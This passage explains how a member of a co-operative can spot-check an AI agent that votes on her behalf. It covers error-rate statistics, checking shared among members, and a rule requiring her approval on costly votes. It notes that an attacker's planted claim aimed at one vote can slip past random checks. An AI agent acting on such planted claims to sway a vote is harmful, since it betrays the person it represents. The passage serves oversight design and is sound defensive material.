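Finding an error is easier than measuring how common errors are. One mistake in ten checks is compatible with almost any error rate up to about 45 percent. Ten correct predictions don't rule out a rate of 20 percent, since an agent with that error rate would pass all ten checks 11 percent of the time. A mismatch may also occur because Ana answered in a hurry, so the agent should show her both answers before it changes her profile.

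Members can share the checking. If the error rate is 5 percent and each of the co-operative's 80 members answers one random check, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one check will find an error.

Random checks are poor at catching a planted claim aimed at a single vote. If Ana's agent casts 100 votes a year and a planted claim affects only the one on heat pumps, ten random checks have a 10 percent chance of including that vote. To cover such cases, she can require the agent to always ask her about certain votes, such as any that would spend more than €1,000 per flat. An attacker can't get round this rule by making the agent more confident, but the rule works only if the agent reads the amount correctly.

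The checks also give the agent a better value for p. Suppose it is 95 percent sure of a group of votes, but checks on many of them show it is wrong 20 percent of the time. It should then set p to 20 percent in the asking rule. At a stake of 10, the expected loss rises from 0.5 to 2, so the agent should start asking Ana about votes it had been casting without her.
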